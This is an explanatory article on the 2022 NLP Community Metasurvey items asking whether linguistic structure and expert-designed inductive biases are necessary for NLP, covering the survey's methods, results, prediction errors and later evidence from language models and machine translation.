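# The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey on whether language technology needs linguistic structure and expert-designed inductive biases

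## What the two survey questions asked

The NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language, whether they agreed with two statements. The first was that representations of language from linguistic theory will be necessary to solve some important problems in NLP. The second was that strong inductive biases (roughly, assumptions that a learning system starts out with) designed by experts will be necessary to solve some important problems in NLP. Respondents answered in May and June 2022 and split almost evenly on both. Julian Michael of New York University and ten co-authors wrote the questionnaire and published the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023).

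Both statements concern an old design question about how much knowledge of language people should build into a system by hand and how much the system should learn from data. By 2022 the field had moved far towards learning from data. Its best-known systems were large language models, which are neural networks with very many parameters, trained mainly to predict text. Agreeing with either statement meant expecting that approach to reach some limit.

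### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, begin with a simple example. Someone shows a learner a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object", and which meaning the learner chooses depends on whether it favours shape or colour.

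Their main case is the English question. From "The zebra does chuckle" a speaker forms "Does the zebra chuckle?", and at least two rules produce that result:

- **Move-first:** take the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (a helping verb such as "does" or "can") and put it at the front.
- **Move-main:** find the auxiliary verb of the main clause and put that one at the front.

The two rules give different results for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". "Don't" comes first but sits inside a relative clause, while "do" belongs to the main clause. Move-main yields "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" Move-first yields "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", which is not English. A learner trained only on the simpler kind of sentence has no evidence for one rule over the other, so its output on the new sentence reveals its bias. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic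 Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, train on 100,000 examples that fit both rules, then test on 10,000 that fit only move-main.

Children consistently follow move-main. Noam Chomsky argued that they do so even though they rarely hear the sentences that would show them which rule is correct, and concluded that people are born with a bias towards rules based on hierarchical structure. Other linguists dispute how rare those sentences are. The argument is relevant to the survey because the second statement's first example of an expert-designed bias is "universal grammar", the usual name for such an inborn bias.

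Linzen and Baroni (2020) point out in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that infinitely many generalisations fit any finite set of data, so a useful learner must have an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some generalisations over others. A neural network's biases come from its architecture and initial weights. NLP therefore needs some inductive bias, and the survey statement is open to dispute only because it specifies "strong" and "expert-designed" biases.

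Many inductive biases are not designed by anyone. McCoy and colleagues compared the LSTM and the GRU, two networks that read a sentence word by word and that engineers often treat as interchangeable. With the same attention mechanism (which lets a network look back at earlier words), the GRU began its question with the main-clause auxiliary 78% of the time and the LSTM 5% of the time, at the median of 100 training runs. Part of the cause seems to be that a GRU keeps its internal values within a fixed range, which may make it harder to count word positions. When they put a similar limit on the LSTM, its figure rose to 43%, a large shift towards move-main caused by a numerical detail with no obvious connection to grammar.

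### Linguistic structure

In the survey, "linguistic structure" means discrete representations taken from linguistic theory, such as word senses, syntax trees and graphs of meaning. For the ambiguous sentence "Ann hit the man with the bat", a word sense specifies whether the bat is an animal or a club, a syntax tree shows whether "with the bat" modifies "hit" or "the man", and a graph of meaning records whether Ann used the bat or the man had it.

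Word sense analysis picks one meaning of a word from an inventory that lists each sense separately. "Bat", for example, can be a wooden club or a flying mammal. A syntax tree groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In "hit the man with the bat", "with the bat" can attach to either "hit" or "the man". A meaning graph omits word order and records who did what to whom, with a node for each event or thing and a labelled link for each relation.

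| | Ann used the bat | The man had the bat |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | bat = club | bat = club |
| Syntax tree, as brackets | (Ann (hit (the man) (with the bat))) | (Ann (hit (the man (with the bat)))) |
| Meaning graph | hit → Ann (agent); hit → man (patient); hit → bat (instrument) | hit → Ann (agent); hit → man (patient); man → bat (possession) |

Adding the animal sense of "bat" gives four analyses, and a reader normally discards two of them without noticing. Such representations are discrete because each analysis has exactly one sense and one tree. They are general-purpose because the same graph can help one program choose the right translation of "bat" and help another answer who was holding it.

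Earlier NLP systems used such analyses as intermediate steps. A translation system might label each word's part of speech, parse the sentence, choose each word's sense, build a representation of the meaning and generate the translation from that. Linzen and Baroni wrote in 2020 that systems based on parse trees or logical formulas had been popular a decade earlier.

End-to-end neural networks dropped the intermediate steps. One network maps the input to the output, and words enter it as vectors, or lists of numbers. Linzen and Baroni give the example of (1, 2.5, 3) for "table", (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) for "desk" and (2.1, −3, 4) for "dog". Similarity between words is a matter of degree, and no single number stands for "noun" or "subject". During training the network computes an output, compares it with the expected one (a translation, or the next word of a text) and adjusts its weights slightly to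 reduce the difference. Nobody supplies a syntactic tree, so any grammar the network learns comes from the text and from general features of its architecture. It may still develop something like a tree internally, but whether it does is a separate question from whether anyone had to supply one.

### What the Bitter Lesson predicts

In February 2018, four years before the survey, the computational linguist Christopher Manning and the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun discussed at Stanford which "innate priors" to build into deep learning systems. Abigail See, who moderated, described the discussion in *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018). Manning held that built-in structure is necessary for learning from less data and for higher-order reasoning. LeCun called structure a "necessary evil" that forces designers to make assumptions that may prove limiting, according to The Gradient's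 *NLP’s generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it*.

A year later, the computer scientist Rich Sutton made a broader case against built-in knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Over the life of one research project, the available computing power looks fixed, so researchers naturally try to improve a system by adding expert knowledge. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and search and learning do better because they can use it. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

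Sutton draws his evidence from the history of AI. In 1997, a computer using massive search defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had worked on methods based on human understanding of the game. Research on Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical systems that did much more computation beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton credits that result with turning all of NLP towards statistics over the following decades.

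Sutton's thesis implies that syntax trees and expert-designed biases will help for a while and then stop mattering as data and computing power grow. They could be useful at every stage without ever being necessary. But the thesis generalizes from a few well-chosen histories, and it doesn't rule out all built-in knowledge. Sutton says modern vision networks still rely on convolution (applying the same small filter at every position in an image) and on certain invariances, which are also inductive biases designed by people.

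Michael and colleagues asked about a strong version of the Bitter Lesson in a separate statement, the scaling item. Agreeing with it means believing that "established existing techniques", scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, will be enough for any important NLP problem. Sutton did not go that far, since one can believe in general methods and still think that the decisive ones have yet to be invented.

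### How the survey worked

Michael and colleagues modeled the survey on the PhilPapers Surveys, in which philosophers reported their own views and guessed those of their profession. They listed many disputed issues, voted on them and kept about 30 statements. In February and March 2022, Michael ran six pilot studies with about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments, mostly in the United States. After taking the survey, participants said in group calls which questions seemed leading or made them want to refuse to answer, and the wording changed accordingly.

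For each statement, respondents could choose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option to make people consider which side they were on, and the instructions told anyone with even a slight leaning to pick one of the "weakly" answers. Respondents could also opt out by saying that they were insufficiently informed, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. The paper reports agreement as the share of people answering "agree" or "weakly agree" among those who took a side. A figure of 50% can therefore include many people who leaned only slightly towards agreeing.

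Each group of statements ended with meta-questions asking respondents to predict what share of the target population would agree with each statement. Respondents chose among five equal ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues averaged the predictions by treating each choice as the midpoint of its range.

The survey targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in three years in the main computational linguistics venues, a group of conferences and journals centred on the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). According to the survey report, 6,323 people qualified. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in this target group (about 5% of it), and the published results cover only them. They were volunteers, not a random sample.

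### What it takes to agree

The first statement, the structure item, is that "Discrete general-purpose representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory" will be "necessary to practically solve some important real-world problems or applications". The second, the inductive-bias item, is the same claim about "Expert-designed strong inductive biases", such as universal grammar, symbolic systems and "cognitively-inspired computational primitives".

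Because the structure item says "some", agreeing with it means believing that there is at least one important problem no system will solve without linguistic structure. A respondent who disagrees must therefore believe that every important problem has at least one solution without it. A translation system that works superbly without syntax would rule out only one such problem. One important problem that remains unsolved is enough to keep the claim from being refuted, and since neither item has a deadline, it could remain unrefuted indefinitely. The published charts shorten the item to "Linguistic structure is necessary", which omits "some" and so reads like a much bolder claim. Respondents did not see the chart labels, as Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) note in the first version of the paper.

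| | Structure item | Inductive-bias item |
|---|---|---|
| What would confirm it | An important problem that systems using senses, trees or meaning graphs solve, and good reason to think no system without them can | An important problem that systems with strong expert-designed biases solve, and good reason to think no more general learner can |
| What would refute it | Solutions to every important problem that use no such representations | Solutions to every important problem from learners with only weak or general biases |

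It is hard to confirm that linguistic structure is necessary, because that requires showing that a problem cannot be solved without it. If adding a parser improves a system, the parser is useful, but a larger system without one may still catch up. Short of a mathematical proof, the best evidence would be a long record of unstructured systems failing to progress on a problem that structured ones handle. Some respondents may have meant only that the first system to solve the problem will contain linguistic structure. That prediction is easier to check, but it could come true even if a general system later overtook the knowledge-based one, which is the pattern Sutton describes.

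If existing techniques are enough to solve every important problem, as the scaling item states, and those techniques contain neither linguistic structure nor strong expert-designed biases, then the other two items are false. But someone who rejects the scaling item can also reject the other two, because what is missing could be a new general method that doesn't draw on linguistics.

A respondent could also answer the structure item and the inductive-bias item differently. DuSell and Cotterell give a network no syntax trees, but they do give it a stack, a memory that returns whatever was stored last, which suits the network to phrases nested inside phrases. The stack is an expert-designed bias, so a respondent could count it towards the inductive-bias item while doubting that it has anything to do with the structure item.

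Respondents had to interpret several terms themselves. "Practically solve" could mean good enough to sell, or reliable on both rare and common constructions. Linzen and Baroni observe that success in applications depends mostly on common constructions, while rare ones are often the most informative for linguistic theory. The stricter reading therefore makes both items easier to accept. "Important" may or may not cover translation for a language with a few thousand speakers and hardly any written text. "Strong" has no threshold, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the attention mechanism in today's networks counts as strong. Michael and colleagues class both items among the survey's "(somewhat) falsifiable predictions", but caution that answers across the survey may partly signal which camp a respondent identifies with.

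The hardest case is structure that a model learns by itself. Linzen and Baroni describe work in which researchers recovered the distances between words in a syntax tree from the internal vectors of a network that had never received a tree. One respondent could take this as support for the structure item, since the structure is present and may be necessary. Another could take it as evidence against the item, since nobody had to provide the structure. The wording slightly favors the second reading, because vectors are not discrete, and Linzen and Baroni warn that a network may not use the information researchers can extract from it. But the structure item does not specify who must supply the representations, whereas the inductive-bias item says "expert-designed", which excludes a bias that a model picked up from its training data.

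## What respondents answered and what they expected others to answer

Of the respondents who took a side, half thought linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problem, and about half thought the same of expert-designed inductive biases. Respondents had expected both views to be less common than they were, and belief in scaling to be far more common. The table gives Michael and colleagues' results for these three items and a fourth, the prediction that linguistics or cognitive science will inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030.

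| | Agreed | Average prediction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling item | 17% | 47% | −30 |
| Structure item | 50% | 38% | +12 |
| Inductive-bias item | 51% | 37% | +14 |
| Most-cited systems of 2030 | 61% | 42% | +19 |

The 30-point error on the scaling item is the largest in the whole survey.

The main text of the version published at the ACL's 2023 conference gives the prediction for the inductive-bias item as 31%, which is almost certainly a misprint. The paper's charts show 37%, and according to its appendix, respondents underestimated agreement with the last three items by 12 to 19 points. A prediction of 31% would be 20 points too low.

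### What the answers imply

At least about a third of respondents believed neither that scaling is enough nor that linguistic structure is necessary. The 17% who accepted the scaling item and the 50% who accepted the structure item add up to 67%, even if nobody accepted both. The remaining 33% expected existing techniques to fall short somewhere but did not think structure was indispensable. (The sum is approximate, because each percentage leaves out people who opted out of that question. Fewer than 20% did so on any question.)

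The same calculation with the inductive-bias item gives 32%. The number of people who rejected all three items is harder to determine. It could be zero if the half who wanted structure and the half who wanted expert-designed biases were mostly different people. But Michael and colleagues report that people who agreed with one of those two items tended to agree with the other, so a sizeable group probably rejected all three. They could have been waiting for a new general learning method, or could have doubted that anyone would ever solve some of the problems.

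The 17% agreement with the scaling item is only limited evidence of skepticism about scale, because the item covers practically any important problem. A respondent who expected larger models to solve nearly everything, but doubted they would solve one difficult application, should have disagreed with it. The structure item is much easier to accept, yet half of the respondents rejected it.

Michael and colleagues infer that many respondents expect "a reversal of the current trend of end-to-end modeling". The answers don't necessarily imply this, because a respondent could expect end-to-end networks to keep dominating the field and still believe that translation for a language with very little written text will need a parser.

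Agreeing with the item about 2030 comes closer to predicting a reversal, and it is the only one of the four items with a near deadline. It requires "clear inspiration" from specific, non-trivial results of the last 50 years of research in linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found the 61% agreement particularly surprising because even the most-cited systems of 2022 seemed not to meet this requirement. Those systems drew little from cognitive science beyond rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens, all much older than 50 years. If so, most respondents were predicting a change within eight years, though some may have interpreted "inspiration" more loosely. The item could also come true while both necessity claims are false, if designers borrow an idea from linguistics that they didn't need.

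### Whether the method of guessing explains the errors

Each prediction was recorded as the midpoint of a 20-point range, so someone who guessed 39% and chose "20–40%" was recorded as predicting 30%. This could shift each prediction, and therefore the average, by at most 10 points. Even if every respondent had meant the top of the chosen range, the average predictions would rise only to 48% for the structure item and 47% for the inductive-bias item, still below the actual 50% and 51%. Some guesses would have been above the midpoint and others below it, so much of the error would cancel out.

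Respondents may also have guessed near 50% when they were unsure, which Michael and colleagues suggest is one reason they expected most issues in the survey to be more evenly contested than they were. This could account for much of the error on the scaling item, where the true figure was 17% and the average guess was 47%. But it can't explain the errors on the structure and inductive-bias items, because the true figures were almost exactly 50% and guesses near 50% made the averages more accurate. These were the only two issues in the survey that were noticeably more controversial than respondents expected. On the 2030 item, guessing near 50% could explain at most 11 of the 19 points of error, because the true figure was 11 points from 50% and the average guess was on the other side.

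Individual respondents were generally poor at guessing, and confidence didn't make them more accurate. In the first version of the paper, respondents who said they were "completely confident" were off by an average of 20.9 points per prediction, the most of any group, while the "slightly confident" did best at 18.5. Random errors would largely have cancelled out in an average over some 300 people, but the average guesses were still off by 12 and 14 points, so respondents must have shared a tendency to guess too low.

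### Who took the survey

If the 327 respondents had been a random sample of the 6,323 eligible authors, the margin of error on a figure near 50% would be about plus or minus 5 points at 95% confidence. The majority view on either item would then be uncertain, but the margin would be too small to explain the 12- and 14-point differences between what respondents answered and what they expected others to answer.

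Michael and colleagues recruited a non-random sample through Twitter, an email to ACL members, Slack channels, posters and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and personal invitations to 568 authors who had published at least eight qualifying papers since 2019. About 37% of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter, and about three quarters used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP. Academics made up 73% of the sample and people in industry 22%. The share of respondents from the United States was 58%, compared with 35% of ACL members. Only 8% came from Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of members, and only 3% came from China, although one of the organisers had advertised the survey on WeChat.

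Michael and colleagues did not reweight the answers because they had no reliable figures for the make-up of the target population. The few respondents from Asia were also unlikely to be typical of researchers there, so giving them more weight would mostly have amplified noise.

Sample bias could account for some of the prediction errors. Respondents predicted the views of everyone eligible for the survey, but the "actual" figures cover only the 327 who volunteered. If researchers who value linguistics were more likely to volunteer, the field as a whole might have been closer to the predicted 38% than to the observed 50%.

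The sample's known biases may have shifted agreement with the structure item in opposite directions. Academics were overrepresented, and they were more likely than industry researchers to say that the field should bring in more insights from other disciplines (85% against 68%). People who said this also tended to think structure necessary, so the surplus of academics may have raised agreement. Americans were also overrepresented, and they were much more likely than Europeans to think that language models could understand language (61% against 31%). People who thought so tended to reject the structure item, so the surplus of Americans may have lowered agreement. Linguists defending their own subject can't fully explain the result, because only 17% of respondents listed linguistic theory and cognitive modelling among their recent subfields, and 12% listed syntax.

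### Who agreed, and what else they believed

Women were much more likely than men to think linguistic structure is necessary (65% to 42%), and the difference was statistically significant. They were also more likely to agree with the inductive-bias item (62% to 49%) and the 2030 item (69% to 57%), but those differences were not significant. Women made up 25% of the sample, close to their 24% share of attendees at the ACL's 2017 conference, so an imbalance between men and women probably didn't distort the overall figures much.

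On average, respondents predicted 38% agreement with the structure item, 4 points below men's actual agreement and 27 points below women's. Men's agreement exceeded the average prediction by more on the other items, by 12 points on the inductive-bias item and 15 on the 2030 item. Respondents may have pictured a typical colleague as a man and judged men's opinions about right on the structure item, but this explanation fits the other items less well.

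Other opinions predicted the answer to the structure item better than gender did. Michael and colleagues measured this with Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and show how far two sets of answers rise and fall together. These are some of the figures for the structure item:

- **Language models could understand language in some non-trivial sense:** −0.38
- **NLP should do more to use insights from other disciplines:** +0.35
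- **The field focuses too much on scale:** +0.34
- **Being a woman:** +0.19

Michael and colleagues describe two camps, language model (LM) "optimists" and "pessimists". The optimists think language models can understand language and expect much from scale. The pessimists think the field overrates scale and should look to linguistics and cognitive science. But the camps are loose. A correlation of 0.38 means that one answer accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in the other (0.38 squared is 0.14). They also searched all the answers for clusters of opinion, and the strongest, which matched the optimists' views, explained 11.7% of the variation. Many respondents must have held some views from each camp.

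### Why respondents guessed too low

Michael and colleagues suspect that public debate gave researchers a false picture of their field. The survey opened shortly after Google presented PaLM, a very large language model, when scaling was a popular subject. If supporters of scaling were the most vocal, others would overestimate how common that view was and underestimate support for linguistics. All four errors in the table are in that direction, as are two others. Respondents predicted that 58% would say the field focused too much on scale, but 72% did. They predicted that 53% would want more insights from other disciplines, but 82% did. The surplus of academics can't fully explain this last gap, because agreement among industry respondents was 68%, still well above the prediction.

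Loud debate doesn't always mislead researchers about what their colleagues think, though. NLP researchers had also argued publicly about whether language models could understand language, yet on average respondents predicted 49% agreement, close to the actual 51%. Perhaps both sides of that argument were heard equally often. The explanation fits the results, but it hasn't been tested directly, because the survey did not measure who speaks up in public.

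Researchers' work may also have been a poor guide to their opinions. Michael and colleagues suggest that the call for more interdisciplinary research could be partly wishful, because many researchers want such work but few know how to get useful results from it. The same could be true of linguistic structure, in which case a researcher who judged colleagues by the end-to-end systems in their papers would underestimate how many had doubts about those systems.

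Some respondents may also have answered to signal which camp they belonged to. A respondent tired of hearing about ever-larger models might have agreed with the structure item in protest, without having a particular unsolved problem in mind. People answering quickly may have replaced a hard question with an easier one, such as whether linguistics is valuable.

Michael and colleagues argue that signalling should affect predictions as much as answers, so the two can still be compared meaningfully. This holds only if respondents foresee the signalling. Someone who agrees with the statement as a protest, but assumes that everyone else will answer literally, will underestimate how many agree. The 50% agreement would then overstate how many people expected structure to prove necessary, and part of the 12-point error would come from signalling that respondents didn't foresee.

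A mistaken picture of the field can still affect research. As Michael and colleagues point out, an early-career researcher may avoid a topic for fear that reviewers will dismiss it, when half of those reviewers might think it essential.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

For surveys that collect both people's answers and their predictions of others' answers, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more common than people predicted, whether or not it has a majority.

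The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, but the actual share is lower, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

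Prelec and colleagues back this up with a simple model. Suppose that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% if it weren't. Everyone knows these two figures but not which case is real, and before consulting their own memory they all consider "yes" somewhat more likely, at odds of 7 to 5. Each person then treats their own answer as evidence:

1. A person who leans towards yes becomes 67% sure of it, and so predicts that about 86% of people will say yes.
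2. A person who leans towards no becomes 83% sure of that, and predicts about 71%.
3. Philadelphia is not in fact the capital, so 67% say yes. The average of everyone's predictions is about 81%.
4. Since 67% is less than 81%, the rule selects "no", although two thirds of people voted the other way.

The predictions always fall between the two possible results, so the true answer always gets more votes than predicted. In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting.

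Applied to the survey, the rule gives "necessary" for both items, because more respondents agreed than predicted (50% against 38% for linguistic structure, and 51% against 37% for expert-designed inductive biases). It also gives "not sufficient" for scaling. Neither recording guesses as midpoints nor having unsure respondents guess 50% could reverse these results alone. But on the structure item, the largest possible rounding error together with a 5-point sampling error would be enough to reverse the result.

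It is much less clear whether the rule works on forecasts, since nobody yet knows the answer and there may be no informed minority. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) applied it to a season of American football, using people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about the sport. They first reported that it had picked 174 of 256 winners, slightly more than the 172.5 for majority voting (a tied vote counts as half). After another researcher, Marcellin Martinie, alerted them to errors caused by a coding mistake, they lowered the figure to 170 in their *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”*, which put the rule slightly behind the majority.

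Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more tests:

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote correct | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games: all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games: students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races: all online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
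| 110 US election races: workers with the best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games: mostly members of basketball and betting forums | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better than majority voting among people who had shown their knowledge in a test. It did worse among people who only described themselves as experts on politics, getting 71.8% of races correct compared with 77.3% for majority voting. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight was more accurate than the rule in all three tests. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Active NLP authors presumably resemble the tested experts more than the general samples, but the rule's advantage among those experts was small, and all these forecasts concerned events a few days away.

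Michael and colleagues knew of the rule but declined to treat the answer it picks as true. They noted that its record on predictions was mixed, and recommended only thinking carefully about why some answers were more popular than expected. Their own explanation for the errors is another reason for caution. The rule assumes that people predict low agreement because they know something about how others would answer in each possible case. If they predicted low agreement because enthusiasts for scaling were loud, "necessary" would be surprisingly popular even if nobody had any special insight into the question. Peker and Wilkening (2025), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, have since developed a way to estimate a bias that forecasters share, but it needs probability forecasts, and the survey recorded only agreement or disagreement.

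Prelec and colleagues also say that the rule can find only the best answer given the evidence respondents have. For this survey, that evidence came from the language models available in mid-2022.

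## How language models fared without built-in linguistics, and what researchers concluded

Language models have become far more capable since mid-2022, and the published designs of leading models still include no component taken from linguistic theory. This rules out some of the problems that respondents may have had in mind when they agreed with the two survey statements, but it doesn't refute either statement.

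### What a current model contains

The clearest evidence comes from models with downloadable weights, because their makers usually publish the architecture too. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that turns input into output by a hidden procedure, possibly with components besides the language model. A closed model could therefore contain a parser, but it probably wouldn't help much, because open models without one are close behind. DeepSeek-AI (2026) estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that its largest model trailed the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months.

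DeepSeek-V4 first cuts text into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. Engineers usually build such a vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. If the text contains only "forest" four times, "oldest" three times and "west" twice, the pairs "es" and "st" each occur nine times, more than any other. Two merges therefore produce "est", which is a superlative ending in "oldest" but has no meaning of its own in "forest" or "west".

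Tokens are discrete, as the survey's item on linguistic structure requires, but they are not grounded in linguistic theory. A token doesn't specify a part of speech, a sense or a place in a phrase. If "bat" is a single token, it has the same number in the vocabulary whether it means the animal or the club, and the network has to infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

The tokens then enter a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. In every layer, the attention mechanism updates each token's vector with information from earlier tokens. The network learns during training how to weight those earlier tokens, and its design doesn't require it to follow a syntax tree.

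DeepSeek's changes to attention mostly reduce computation and memory use. Most layers of the largest model, V4-Pro, condense the stored information about earlier text, some by a factor of 4 and others by a factor of 128, and keep the latest 128 tokens in full. They condense by position, so they can cut across phrases. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory that its predecessor needed. Keeping recent text in more detail is an expert-designed inductive bias, but it would suit almost any sequence in which nearby items matter most.

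Each layer also contains many small networks called "experts", and V4-Pro uses a few of them for each token. Nobody assigns one expert to verbs and another to relative clauses. In most layers, the model learns which experts to use. In the first three, a fixed formula chooses them using only the token's number, so "bat" goes to the same experts whichever meaning it has.

The designers of Kimi K3, another very large Chinese model, also prioritised the kind of engineering that the Bitter Lesson favours. Kimi (2026) describes new ways of passing information along the text and between layers, which together with better training made K3 use computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

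Training doesn't explicitly add linguistic structure either. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro to predict upcoming tokens in 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other text. It then used worked examples and rewards for good answers to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Finally, it taught a single model to imitate them all.

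The training text may still contain some linguistics. Grammar books and collections of hand-drawn syntax trees are available online, and a training set of trillions of tokens probably includes some of them. Outsiders can rarely check, because few developers publish their data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception and releases the training data and code for six models. Its developers chose their mix of data based on the benchmark scores they expected it to produce. With such a release, researchers could remove the linguistic material, retrain a model and see which abilities it loses.

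The transformer's lack of linguistics was deliberate. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, one of 19 current and former NLP researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed in 2025, recalled an early talk by Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors. She said he was "almost trolling a bit" as he stressed how little the design drew on insights about language and how well it worked anyway. The academics in the audience mostly concluded that it was "all just hacks".

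### Machine translation

Translation is a good test of what models lose without linguistic structure, because older translation systems relied on it. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the annual comparison of systems run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). It covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Participants submitted 36 of the systems, and the rest were large language models and online translation services added by the organisers. To make the test harder, the organisers used a program that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, and kept the most difficult news, speech and social media texts. Humans judged the translations for half of the pairs, and for most of those, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation.

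Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs, so in the other nine at least one system did better than the human translator. Automatic scoring ranked a different system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

The ranking doesn't show that the winning translations were good. The target languages included Bhojpuri and Maasai, and the best translation into Maasai could still be poor. All the source texts were in Czech, English or Japanese, so the test also didn't cover translation from a language with little written text.

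The remaining weaknesses leave some room for the survey's claim that language technology needs linguistic structure. In some language pairs, the best systems still struggled with non-standard text, complex language, specialised terms, and the choice and agreement of grammatical gender. Syntax trees might help with agreement and complex sentences, since they show which words belong together. They would help less with speech, the hardest kind of text in the test, because the difficulty there probably came from errors in the automatic transcripts.

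Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India gave Quanta Magazine an example of a translation difficulty that correct parses and word senses would not resolve. A maths problem about dividing a key lime pie can be translated correctly into Hindi and still puzzle most readers in India, who don't know what a key lime pie is. The translator would also need to know what to replace the pie with.

By 2026 some translation tests had become too easy for the best systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, says these systems have mostly "solved" WMT24++, which tests translation from English into 55 languages and dialects. It describes the 2026 WMT test as much harder. Whether anyone has "practically solved" translation therefore depends partly on how hard the test is.

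*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that shows how far the methods have moved from parsing. A language model writes a translation and refines it several times, producing a pool of candidates. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one that wins the most comparisons becomes the final translation. The team used this method for all 23 translation directions.

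In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge also placed general-purpose models near the top. It gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for translations that people wrote from scratch. Without human judgments, there was no way to tell whether the judge scored polished text higher or marked human translators down for departing from the wording of the original.

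Human annotators marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems in the 2026 evaluation and graded 49.1% of them as major, according to *In the Blind* (2026). But the released data does not record the type of each error, so it can't show how many involved syntax or word sense.

### Whether symbolic tools count

The inductive-bias item gives "symbolic systems" as an example of an expert-designed bias. These systems apply explicit rules to symbols, as a computer program or a logical proof does. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the idea that AI needs only scaling, and point to large models' persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. They consider combining neural networks with symbolic methods the "most promising path" to robust reasoning, particularly where people need explanations and trustworthy systems. This is a weaker claim than the survey item's, which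 is that expert-designed biases are necessary.

Others doubt that combining symbolic methods with neural networks is promising at all. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Sutton calls adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element "probably a mistake", and the article reports LeCun's view that such approaches are "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. Defenders can point to Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves, but chess has a short, complete set of rules that common-sense knowledge lacks. The Cyc project began writing common-sense knowledge down as logical rules in 1984 and now has more than 25 million of them. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea", because so many of the rules have exceptions.

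A robotics experiment by Jiayuan Mao is better evidence for symbolic methods. A neural network identifies the objects in a scene, and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says that a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combined system needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. These figures suggest that symbolic structure is useful, especially when data is scarce, but not necessary for this task, because the purely neural system can reach the same accuracy with more data.

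Whether such a system has a different inductive bias depends on where the symbols enter:

| Example | Role of the symbolic part | Does it change what the network learns? |
|---|---|---|
| Mao's robotics system | Works out relations between objects that the network recognises | Yes, because the network has to learn only recognition |
| AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad problems | Produces the problems that train the network | Yes, but through the data |
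| Program-Aided Language model | Runs Python code that a language model writes | No, if the model uses it only after training |
| Proof checker | Accepts or rejects the steps of a proof | Only if training rewards accepted proofs |

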